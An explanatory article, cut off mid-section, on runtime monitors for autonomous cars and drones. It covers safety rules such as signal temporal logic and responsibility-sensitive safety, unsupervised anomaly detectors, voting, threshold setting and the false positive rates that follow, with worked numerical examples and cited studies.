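# Combining safety rules and unsupervised anomaly detectors in runtime monitors for autonomous vehicles

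## What does a runtime monitor do, and why use two kinds of check?

A runtime monitor is software that checks the inputs and outputs of an autonomous vehicle's driving software while the vehicle operates, and reports when a check fails. "Autonomous vehicle" here covers both cars and drones. The monitor runs alongside the driving software and does not drive the vehicle itself. Some monitors run two checks in parallel. One evaluates explicit safety rules, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, and the other compares the signals with a statistical model of normal operation. Monitors use both because each tends to miss different problems, but designers then have to decide what the monitor should do when only one check fails.

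### The driving pipeline and its signals

Many automated cars run software split into modules. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes five modules. Localization estimates the car's position and heading from satellite positioning, motion sensors and a laser scanner that measures distances (lidar). Perception detects and tracks surrounding road users. Prediction estimates where they will go next, planning generates a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

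A monitor can read the messages that pass between these modules. Suppose a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van. Perception outputs an object with a position, heading and speed, and prediction adds a likely path. Planning outputs waypoints that lead around the cyclist, and control outputs a braking command. A problem may appear in any one of these messages, such as when the cyclist vanishes from the object list for half a second, or only in a comparison between two of them, such as when the planned path crosses the predicted one. Cheng and colleagues stress the second possibility because no single module gives a full view of the collision risk.

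Some newer cars use an end-to-end system instead, in which one neural network maps sensor data directly to driving actions or a path. Such a system produces fewer readable intermediate messages, so a monitor has to use the sensor data, the final output and whatever it can extract from inside the network.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement for drones. A flight control program reads the GPS receiver, barometer, accelerometers and gyroscopes and sends commands to the motors. It follows either a preset route or instructions from a ground control station. Most industrial drones log all of this, and a program on board or at the ground station can read the log during the flight. A drone monitor therefore works mostly with physical quantities such as roll, throttle and altitude, while a car monitor often works with lists of detected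 objects. This difference is one reason to be careful about applying drone results to cars.

### Why testing before release leaves gaps

The simplest argument for monitoring cars in operation is that showing they are safe beforehand would take too many miles of test driving. If a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester therefore needs about 3/*r* miles without a death. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that a car matches them takes about 300 million miles without a death, and showing that it is safer takes far more. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, put the requirement at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the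 test fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. The robotaxi company Waymo reported more than 100 million fully autonomous miles by December 2025, but a company gathers mileage on that scale by putting its cars into service before such testing is complete.

Simulation is cheaper, but there are too many possible situations to simulate them all. At a single intersection in one kind of weather, a tester can vary the position, speed and starting time of every vehicle. Ten such settings with ten values each make ten billion combinations.

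Two recent cases show the kinds of problem that safeguards on real cars can miss. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. The cars also sometimes asked remote staff for a confirmation check, which had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had prepared for dark signals, but not for an outage this large. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway driving after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones.

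In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules require simulation, track tests and road trials before release, and continuous performance monitoring afterwards, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This monitoring collects evidence about how vehicles perform in the field. A runtime monitor has the narrower job of raising an alert about one vehicle while there may still be time to act, though its records can also be used as part of that evidence.

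### Reporting, intervening and the recipients of an alert

Some monitors only report. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) translated parts of the UK Highway Code into conditions that a computer can evaluate as pass or fail at every time step. They applied the conditions both in simulation and in a runtime monitoring system. The monitor records failed conditions but does not affect the driving. After a crash, this record can help establish whether the car was obeying the rules of the road.

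Other monitors intervene. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes planning systems that test a proposed path against a formal rule, such as a speed limit, before the car follows it. If the path breaks the rule, the system rejects it or a safety supervisor intervenes. One monitor in the survey can trigger emergency braking when a distance or speed crosses a threshold.

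The difference matters because a monitor can detect failures well and still not improve outcomes by acting on them. *RESCUE* (2026) examined this for vision-language-action models, robot controllers that turn images and a written instruction into movements. It applied five detection and timing criteria to 15 pairings of a monitor with a test condition, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks. Yet in the two main conditions, no monitor showed a statistically clear benefit over never intervening. Keeping the same alarm but changing the action it triggered could improve the outcome, though not enough to make the monitor worthwhile overall. This evidence applies to cars and drones only by analogy, but the reasoning carries over, because an emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause harm that recall doesn't measure.

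An alert can go to the vehicle's fallback system, a remote operator or engineers. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, built for a real car, that alerts all three. The fallback is a simpler or safer mode, which in this design can be an emergency stop or a switch from AI-based perception to geometric processing of lidar data. When the onboard system cannot resolve a problem, an alert goes to an operator in a remote control centre, who can change the driving mode, stop the car or, in severe cases, drive it remotely. Every flag also starts a recording, which engineers later use to find faults and retrain the perception models.

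Aslam and colleagues tried the design on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In one test they blocked the car's path with a box that had a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the box as a truck, but the lidar model did not classify it as a vehicle. This disagreement exceeded a threshold taken from a hazard analysis, so the car made an emergency stop. The evaluation was qualitative. The team tested its rule-like monitor and its anomaly monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the backup perception system.

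These recipients need different things. A fallback system may have a fraction of a second and can use little more than a yes or a no. A remote operator has more time but limited attention, as the San Francisco backlog showed, and may also have limited powers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles, a remote operator can request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, but must not drive. Engineers reading logs the next day can tolerate many more false alarms than either. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey of people who develop autonomous systems in several industries. The most common runtime check was whether variables had acceptable values (29%), and the most common response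 to a failed check was to notify a human operator (30%). Practice may well have changed since the survey.

### Safety rules, anomaly detectors and their error rates

A safety rule is an explicit condition that the vehicle's signals should satisfy. Experts write the rules, or software mines them from logs and people then review them. Many rules for cars use time to collision, which for two vehicles in line is the distance between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds, so it violates a rule that sets a minimum of 4 seconds.

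An unsupervised anomaly detector is a model fitted to data without fault labels, usually from normal operation, that scores how unusual new data is. Tan and colleagues favour doing without labels on drones because anomalies are volatile and labelling takes a lot of manual work, even when people know that an anomaly occurred. Other learned monitors do use labels, such as the one Cheng and colleagues trained on simulated drives with the moments before a collision labelled.

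Each check produces a flag, which is a yes-or-no output at one moment. A rule produces its flag directly, and a detector does so by comparing its score with a threshold. An alert is the single message the monitor sends to an operator or the fallback system after merging the flags.

Three rates describe how well a check performs. Take 1,000 moments of driving, with invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
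| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty or unsafe | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Normal | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty or unsafe moments that the check flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of normal moments that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged moments that are truly faulty or unsafe, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

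So nearly three-quarters of the flags from a check with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate are false, because normal moments vastly outnumber unsafe ones. The imbalance is much worse in real driving than in the table. With 20 unsafe moments in a million, the same check would produce 18 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones. Cheng and colleagues used a 5% false positive rate as one of their two targets for simulated cars, so the figure is not artificially high. At ten moments per second, that rate produces a false flag every two seconds on average, so a monitor cannot simply pass each flag on as an alert.

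### What each check misses

Under a common American guideline, drivers should keep a three-second gap to the car ahead, which is 60 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022) measured how well traffic in six American cities followed this guideline, using 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public motion dataset. Just over half the drivers kept the full gap, and most of the rest fell short by less than a quarter. An anomaly detector fitted to such data would not flag a 45-metre gap at 20 metres per second, because the data contains many like it, though it might flag extreme tailgating, which was rare. A rule that compares the gap with three times the speed would flag the 45-metre gap immediately.

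The measured violation rate depends on how the rule is written. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) used a different definition of safe distance, with a one-second reaction time, and found that drivers in German traffic data were too close about 8% of the time. That is much rarer than in the American figures, but still common enough for a detector to learn as normal.

A drone with a chipped propeller might keep its altitude, roll and throttle within their permitted ranges, so every rule passes. But its accelerometer might pick up a faint vibration at a frequency that never appears in logs of healthy flights. Nobody anticipated that frequency, so no rule covers it. An unsupervised detector that receives vibration data can still give the moment a high anomaly score, because it does not need a description of the fault. RADD, the monitor that Tan and colleagues tested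 on simulated drones, therefore uses rules for the anomalies that engineers expect and unsupervised models for those they do not.

Both examples assume that the signals are correct. If a car's perception module misses the vehicle ahead, a rule on following distance has no distance to test and passes. For a detector that uses the same object list, the input looks like an ordinary empty road. A second check helps only when it catches something the first misses, and two checks that share a faulty input can miss the same thing. The second check also adds false positives of its own.

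### Breaking a rule, being unusual and being dangerous

A rule flag means that a condition failed, and a detector flag means that the data differs from what the model was fitted to. Neither flag directly indicates danger, which depends on what is likely to happen next.

Many rule violations are neither unusual nor very dangerous, such as when drivers leave slightly short gaps. Bogdoll and colleagues note that people accept small deviations from traffic rules, and that unusual situations often require them. Harper and colleagues point out that violations differ in severity, which a pass-or-fail check cannot measure.

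Unusual things can also be harmless. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie, which their anomaly monitor would flag because the training data contained no wheelies. Their parking-lot tests showed that a hazard can also go unflagged once it is familiar. In the first test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The monitor flagged an anomaly because the training data had no pedestrians in that posture, and the car stopped. The team then retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the test. The monitor raised no flag, although the person was just as much at risk. This was the intended result, since the perception model now recognised a pedestrian and the rest of the driving software could respond to one.

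A situation can also be dangerous when the car breaks no rule and nothing looks unusual. For example, low sun may hide a pedestrian from the camera while the car obeys its distance and speed rules in ordinary evening traffic. The European Commission's regulation treats such hazards, which arise without a fault in the system, separately from those caused by malfunctions. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that *can* cause a failure, so a fault does not necessarily lead to harm.

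The distinction also affects the error rates, because experimenters must decide which moments count as "truly faulty or unsafe" before they can calculate recall. Cheng and colleagues count a moment in a simulated drive as unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds. They took that interval from research on seat-belt tensioners and warn that it may not leave enough time to intervene. An experimenter who disables a drone's sensor in simulation may instead count every moment after the fault begins, even if the drone flies on without trouble. A recall of 90% therefore means something different under each definition.

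## How are safety rules checked while a vehicle is moving?

A program can check a rule only after someone has expressed it in terms of the vehicle's signals. Chinese traffic regulations, for example, prohibit vehicles from passing a red light unless they are turning right. To check this, a program needs a distance from the junction at which the rule starts to apply and a speed that counts as stopping. In *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), the car's speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within 3 seconds whenever the light is red, the car is less than 2 metres from the stop line or junction, and it is not turning right. Engineers added these numbers to make the regulation less vague, and can change them.

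Some rules also need signals that a car may lack. The same regulations require fog lights and hazard lights on foggy days. Sun and colleagues apply this rule when fog reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That value is easy to obtain in a simulator, where they tested their system, but a real car would need some way to measure fog.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Sun and colleagues write their rules in a language based on signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements that change over time. Its basic element is a comparison, such as "the gap is greater than 20 metres". Users join comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "if... then", and add time with operators such as "always" and "eventually within T seconds". The red-light rule is "always, if the car is at a red light, it eventually stops within 3 seconds".

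The logic gives each rule a robustness value as well as a yes or no. This value is the margin by which the rule holds or, if negative, the margin by which it fails. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, illustrate it with a control signal that must never exceed 1.1. One run peaks 0.048 below the limit, for a robustness of +0.048, and another exceeds the limit by 0.198, for a robustness of −0.198. Their software, also called RTAMT, generates monitors from such rules.

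The calculation needs little more than subtraction, minimums and maximums. Suppose the gap to the car ahead must always be greater than 20 metres, and the monitor takes one reading per second (the numbers are invented):

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap (m) | 26 | 23 | 19 | 22 | 27 |
| Margin over 20 m | +6 | +3 | −1 | +2 | +7 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, so the rule fails with a robustness of −1 metre. "Eventually" takes the largest, so a weaker rule requiring the gap to exceed 20 metres at some point in these four seconds holds by 7 metres. Similarly, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. The monitor raises its flag when the robustness drops below zero, though a designer could set it to warn earlier, at a small positive value. Robustness must be interpreted carefully when a rule mixes units, because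 the deciding margin in the red-light rule, for example, may be in metres at one moment and in metres per second at the next.

Most people would accept the dip at 2 seconds because the gap soon recovered. A designer can allow for this with a rule that the gap must exceed 25 metres within 2 seconds of falling below 20 metres. The dip satisfies this rule because the gap reaches 27 metres at 4 seconds, but the monitor can't confirm that until then. RTAMT postpones its result for such rules until the time window has closed. For the red-light rule, it could therefore flag a violation 3 seconds after the car reached the line, which is acceptable for a log but much too late for an emergency stop.

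A positive robustness value can also mean only that the rule did not apply. At time 0 the new rule holds with a robustness of +6, but only because the gap is 6 metres above the level at which the rule starts to apply. An if-then rule holds whenever its "if" part is false, so a car that never meets a red light always satisfies the red-light rule. RTAMT supports a variant of the logic that separates inputs from outputs, which lets engineers identify rules that held only because nothing triggered them.

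A monitor can avoid this delay by checking the car's plan instead of its past. REDriver evaluates each planned path together with predictions about traffic and lights. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the car is 44 metres from a green light, so a check of its current state would find nothing wrong at the junction. Eight seconds into the plan, the car is 0.75 metres past the stop line and moving at 3.9 metres per second, and the predicted light is red. Finding this violation in the plan leaves time to change the path. In simulation, REDriver made the open-source driving system Apollo significantly more compliant with Chinese traffic law, but its checks are reliable only if the predictions are accurate.

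### Time to collision and the safe following distance

One of the simplest safety rules for cars uses time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, but the result depends on which vehicle counts as the one ahead. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) works through a computed scene in which a car travelling at 5 metres per second is about to leave a lane that splits in two. Each branch has a car 5.5 metres ahead, travelling at 5 metres per second on the left and 2 metres per second on the right. If the first car goes right, it closes at 3 metres per second, so its time to collision is about 1.8 seconds and it breaks a two-second rule. If it goes left, the gap does not close and the rule holds. MakSafe gives a separate verdict for each choice, assuming the other cars keep their current acceleration.

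Under that assumption, the time to collision is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, even if they are a metre apart. The flag can therefore come only after the lead car has begun to slow down.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), deals with this by requiring a gap large enough for sudden hard braking. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The required gap *d* is:

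*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* is the speed of the lead car and *ρ* is the response time of the car behind. The car behind accelerates at no more than *a* during that time and then brakes at no less than *b*, while the lead car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it starts to brake, assuming the worst case, in which it accelerates at *a* until then. The third term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last term is the lead car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

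Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s². The car behind reaches 21.5 metres per second before it brakes, so:

*d* = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43.2 metres

The 45-metre gap that broke the three-second guideline passes this rule with a robustness of +1.8 metres. If the lead car slows to 18 metres per second, the required gap grows to 47.9 metres and the gap fails the rule. With the same braking values, the car in the MakSafe scene would need a gap of 6.6 metres behind the car on the left. The gap is 5.5 metres, so RSS would flag the choice that the two-second rule allows.

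An RSS flag marks the moment when the car has to respond, and does not mean that a crash is coming. During the response time the car may still accelerate up to the assumed limit, but after that it must brake by at least 4 m/s² until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided that the lead car never reverses or brakes harder than assumed. Lead cars rarely brake that hard, so often nothing bad will follow a flag. The full model also includes a sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) defines a situation as dangerous only if the cars violate both distances, so a car driving alongside in the next lane does not trigger the rule.

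The proof also relies on the lead car being able to brake harder than the car behind. Koopman, Osyk and Weast showed in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that the formula can be wrong without that condition, because it compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second with braking of 8 m/s² comes up behind one travelling at 20 metres per second with braking of 4 m/s², and both brake at once. Their braking distances are 56.25 and 50 metres, so the formula requires a gap of only 6.25 metres. But the faster car gains 12.5 metres on the slower one before their speeds match, so they would collide if the gap were 7 metres, even though that gap satisfies the formula. Koopman and colleagues added a second equation to cover such cases.

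### Sixty rules on a real drive

A monitor on a moving vehicle has to finish all its checks before the next readings arrive. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tested whether cheap hardware can keep up. A Raspberry Pi 4, which costs about $55, was placed in the boot of an autonomous vehicle that then drove 87 kilometres on city roads and highways. For two hours, the computer evaluated 60 rules 85 times a second, which left 11.76 milliseconds for each cycle. The average cycle took 9.57 milliseconds and the slowest took 11.09, so the computer met the deadline in all 612,000 cycles, though with little time to spare.

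To save time, SENTIL evaluates "always" without searching the whole window for the smallest margin at every cycle. When a new reading arrives, SENTIL discards every older reading with a larger margin. The new reading will stay in the window longer than those would, so none of them can become the minimum.

Some of the 60 rules were probabilistic, such as a limit on the probability of a collision in the next few seconds. SENTIL evaluates such a rule by generating many versions of the sensor readings from a model of the sensors' errors and calculating the share of versions in which the rule holds. Quansah and Bonnah give an example from a separate test in the driving simulator CARLA. At a congested intersection, the simulated car stayed within its lane tolerance of 0.3 metres, so it satisfied the ordinary rule. But the pedestrians' paths were uncertain, and the estimated probability of avoiding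 a collision over the next 10 seconds fell to 94%, below the required 99%. The car slowed and left more room, and the probability recovered within 1.8 seconds.

The monitor on the real vehicle detected 23 violations, three of them drops in the collision-free probability while the vehicle merged in dense traffic. The drive is good evidence of the monitor's speed but not of how well it detects hazards. Quansah and Bonnah had no independent record of the hazards on the route, so recall, the share of hazards that the monitor detected, cannot be calculated. Precision is also unknown, because the count does not show how many of the 23 violations were dangerous. Stricter thresholds could also have produced a higher count on the same drive.

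### How rules fail

Sometimes no rule covers the hazard. Suppose a car keeps a safe distance from the van ahead, and the van swerves, revealing a stationary lorry. A rule about the vehicle directly ahead is satisfied until the van moves, and by then the lorry may be too close. Koopman and colleagues list this manoeuvre among the events that the following-distance guarantee does not cover. Another is a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the lead car faster than its brakes could.

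A rule can also have the wrong threshold. Koopman and colleagues calculated that two cars travelling at 25 metres per second need a gap of anywhere from 1.4 metres, if the rear car brakes far better, to 727 metres, if the rear car is on ice and the lead car is on a good surface. In the worked example above, suppose that snow cuts the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the lead car, on a cleared track, still brakes at 8 m/s². The required gap rises from 43 to 101 metres, but a monitor that still uses the old braking value would accept a gap of 45 metres.

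Engineers can't solve this by assuming the worst everywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if engineers put no limit on the lead car's braking, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set reasonable values. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, each with its own limits. The vehicle switches between sets as conditions change, so the rule is only as reliable as the vehicle's detection of those conditions.

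Other rules are sound in general but do not suit every situation. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in a car's path. The car should veer into the next lane if it can do so without causing another crash, even though this breaks rules about lane lines. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance so that a planner can break a minor rule to satisfy a major one. A monitor could use the same ranking to give a lane violation less weight while the car is avoiding a collision.

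Finally, a correct rule can receive false inputs. If perception places the lead car 45 metres away when it is really 41 metres away, the RSS rule in the worked example passes by 1.8 metres when it should fail by 2.2. SENTIL's model of sensor errors can help with inaccuracies like this, but not with a pedestrian whom perception has missed, because there is no reading to vary.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) account for inaccurate inputs by subtracting an allowance for error from their monitor's robustness estimate, which is based on images alone. They run the monitor on recorded drives with known true values, measure how far it overestimates robustness, and choose an allowance that covers the error at least 90% of the time. The monitor then certifies a moment as safe only if the estimate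 is still positive after the subtraction. The guarantee holds for new drives that resemble the recorded ones.

The test used recordings of real traffic from Waymo's dataset, converted into simple overhead images, so it did not include the errors of a real camera. One rule, on clearance ahead, held at nearly every moment, and the better of the two designs certified 97% of moments. A harder rule held at 62% of moments, and the same design certified only 33%. Requiring the guarantee to cover every moment of a drive at once reduced the figure to 4%. A monitor that flagged every uncertified moment would therefore flag most moments under the harder rule.

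### Writing and refining rules

Encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for highway driving. One method described in the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* translates legal text into structured English and then into logic. Legal experts help check that the result matches the law's intent. Tan and colleagues instead used software to mine candidate rules from drone logs.

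Rules may need revision when they stop matching what a vehicle does. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) used large language models to repair a rule that predicts whether a simulated car will stay in its lane. The original rule was wrong on 27 of 198 simulated runs. For such mismatches, their method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the outcome match the rule, which indicates roughly where a threshold should be. A language model uses this evidence and a grammar of permitted expressions to propose a small revision. All eight model variants they tried produced a rule with no mismatches.

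This evidence is weaker than it seems because Gaaloul and colleagues scored the revised rules on the same 198 runs. Some models also added upper limits or new variables with no basis in the stated operating conditions. The revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5 received full marks for its explanation but only 0.2 out of 1 for whether its conditions were justified.

Gaaloul and colleagues explain their method with an odd example. The original rule predicts a safe outcome when the vehicle in front is *less* than 5 units away, and the revision changes this to less than 4.1. Such a rule might fit lane-keeping results in a simulator, but a monitor that used it on the road would classify driving very close to the car ahead as safe. Someone who understands driving would have to catch that before the rule went into a vehicle.

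## How does an unsupervised detector decide that something is abnormal?

An unsupervised detector's limits on what counts as normal come from data. Engineers choose the measurements (features) the detector will use, fit a model to data from normal operation, and set a threshold for the model's scores.

A detector can detect only faults that affect the features it uses. The units of those features also matter, since many detectors measure distances between readings. If altitude is in metres and roll is in radians, a one-metre climb counts as much as a roll of 57 degrees. Engineers therefore usually rescale the features, for example by dividing each by its typical spread. Tan and colleagues did not rescale the features in RADD, their monitor for simulated drones, because they thought doing so might distort the absolute values of position, speed and angle.

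### Five detectors and one example

RADD uses five classical detectors, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a drone's log has two features, forward speed and tilt, rescaled to comparable units. Readings from healthy flights form two groups, hovering and cruising. Hovering readings lie within 0.5 units of the point (0, 0), and a typical one is about 0.1 units from its nearest neighbours. Cruising readings vary more. They lie within 4 units of (10, 10), and a typical one is about 1 unit from its nearest neighbours.

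Three new readings arrive. Reading A, at (11, 9), comes from ordinary cruising. Reading B, at (1.5, 0), is just outside the hovering group and might come from a drone that drifts when it should hold still. Reading C, at (10, 0), comes from a drone that is moving fast without tilting.

| Detector | What it measures | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-means | Distance to nearest group centre, limit 4 | 1.4, pass | 1.5, pass | 10, flag |
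| DBSCAN | Whether a dense area lies within 1.2 units | Yes, pass | Yes, pass | No, flag |
| OPTICS | Sharp rise in distance from similar readings | No, pass | Yes, flag | Yes, flag |
| Local outlier factor | Neighbours' density divided by own density | 1, pass | 10, flag | 6, flag |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a smooth frontier | Inside, pass | Inside, pass | Outside, flag |

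K-means divides the data into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each reading to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its readings, and repeats until the centres stop moving. A detector can use the distance to the nearest centre as its anomaly score. In this example, a single limit has to be about 4 to accept all normal cruising, which is far too loose for the hovering group. A separate limit for each group would catch B.

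DBSCAN counts a reading as dense if enough others lie within a chosen radius, and joins neighbouring dense readings into clusters. It flags a reading as "noise" if there is no dense reading within that radius. With a radius of 1.2, B passes because hovering readings lie 1 unit away. A radius of 0.5 would flag B, but it would also flag every cruising reading. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) uses a similar layout, with a loose cluster of 400 points and a tight one of 100, to show that a single distance limit can't always suit both.

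OPTICS orders the readings, keeping close neighbours together, and records the distance needed to reach each one, so it does not need a single radius. Clusters appear as runs of small distances. In the example, the distance is about 0.1 throughout the hovering group and jumps to about 1 at B, so a detector that looks for sharp rises flags B. A detector that applied a single cutoff to all the distances would behave much like DBSCAN.

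The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced, compares a reading's density with that of its neighbours. Leaving out a step that smooths very short distances, density is 1 divided by the average distance to the *k* nearest neighbours, and:

local outlier factor = average density of the neighbours / density of the reading

B is about 1 unit from its neighbours, so its density is 1. Those neighbours are 0.1 units from their own neighbours, so their density is 10 and B's factor is 10. C is about 6 units from the edge of the cruising group, where the density is 1, so its factor is 6. B therefore scores higher than C, even though B is much closer to normal data. Readings deep inside either group score about 1.

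A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data. It adds up a new reading's similarity to selected training readings, and flags the reading if the total is too low. Engineers choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. A slow fall gives a smooth boundary with B inside it, while a fast fall would exclude B but might also exclude the gaps between cruising readings. Engineers also set a parameter called nu, which corresponds to the probability that a new but normal reading falls outside the boundary, according to *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide to the machine learning library scikit-learn.

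### Majority voting

The unsupervised half of the monitor reports an anomaly when at least three of RADD's five detectors find one. In the example, all five detectors flag C but only two flag B, so this half of the monitor accepts B.

Voting works well when most of the detectors can recognise a fault and their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five detectors has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote has a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of only 0.12%. But if each detector has a recall of only 30%, the vote's recall drops to 16%. Detectors that use the same features tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting.

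Both effects appear in Tan and colleagues' simulated flights. On flights without faults, the local outlier factor flagged 87% of the readings and the support vector machine flagged 15%. The other three detectors flagged almost nothing, so the vote's false positive rate was 0.58%. The training flights all followed the same four waypoints, but the test flights used random ones. Since the features included the drone's raw position, the local outlier factor probably flagged healthy drones because they were in unfamiliar places.

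In a steady wind that the drone could still fly through, the majority vote flagged only about 1% of the readings. The local outlier factor flagged 96% of them, but it also flagged most normal readings. OPTICS was more informative because it flagged half of the windy readings and none of the normal ones. The vote discarded this information because most of the other detectors didn't flag those windy readings.

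### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and tries to rebuild the input from that code. Engineers train it on normal data, so it learns to preserve the patterns in that data. It should rebuild unfamiliar inputs less accurately, so the difference between input and output, called the reconstruction error, serves as the anomaly score.

For example, suppose the input consists of a car's front and rear wheel speeds and the code is a single number. The two speeds are nearly equal in normal driving, so the network can store their average and output it twice. An input of (20, 20) comes back unchanged, so the error is zero. If the rear wheel partially locks and the input is (20, 10), the output is (15, 15) and the mean squared error is 25, even though neither speed is unusual by itself.

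In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to camera images. Their detector, SelfOracle, monitored neural networks that steered a simulated car around three tracks. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on images from normal laps, then scored each new image by the average squared difference between its pixels and those of the autoencoder's reconstruction. SelfOracle averaged this error over several frames so that one odd image would not trigger a flag. To test it, they added rain, snow, fog and darkness until the car crashed or left the road.

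SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In one case the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of about 0.038. The threshold that leaves 1% of the curve above it is about 0.065. A low false positive rate was easy to achieve but did not guarantee a useful detector. At this 1% setting, one type of autoencoder raised no flags at all.

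### Setting the threshold

Engineers can also set a threshold directly from the scores, without fitting a curve. Suppose they run a detector on 1,000 normal readings that they did not use to fit it, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If they set the threshold at the 990th score, which is the 99th percentile, ten readings exceed it. Future normal readings will exceed it about 1% of the time if they resemble these 1,000.

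Scores can shift when conditions change, while the threshold stays fixed. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is set at the 99th percentile, about 14.7. If rain raises every score by 2, about 9% of normal readings exceed the threshold instead of 1%.

Stocco and colleagues measured a similar rise with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a range of possible codes, on their simulated tracks. With a target false positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flagged 0.2% of normal three-second windows in familiar conditions and 5.2% when the weather or light had changed. With a 5% target, the rates were 4.6% and 11.9%. They counted a window as normal if no crash or road departure followed shortly, so some of these false positives were correct responses to unfamiliar conditions.

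A small calibration set also makes the false positive rate uncertain. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, points out that 150 normal images cannot guarantee a 1% false positive rate with 95% confidence. Even if engineers set the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores, the probability that more than 1% of future normal images will exceed it is 0.99^150, or 22%. They need 299 scores to bring this below 5%. The scores must also be independent, which is hard to achieve with vehicle data because 300 consecutive readings at ten per second cover only 30 seconds of one drive.

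### Two recent detectors for vehicle telemetry

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a vehicle records about itself, such as speed, steering and battery current. Some faults appear as sudden spikes and others as slow drifts, and a model that handles one kind well may handle the other badly. *STREAM-VAE* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2025) addresses this with a variational autoencoder with two internal paths. One follows a smoothed version of the signal, and the other follows what remains after subtracting the smooth part.

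STREAM-VAE predicts a value for each signal and also how much the signal should vary around it. Apart from a constant, the score for one signal is:

score = (error)² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*

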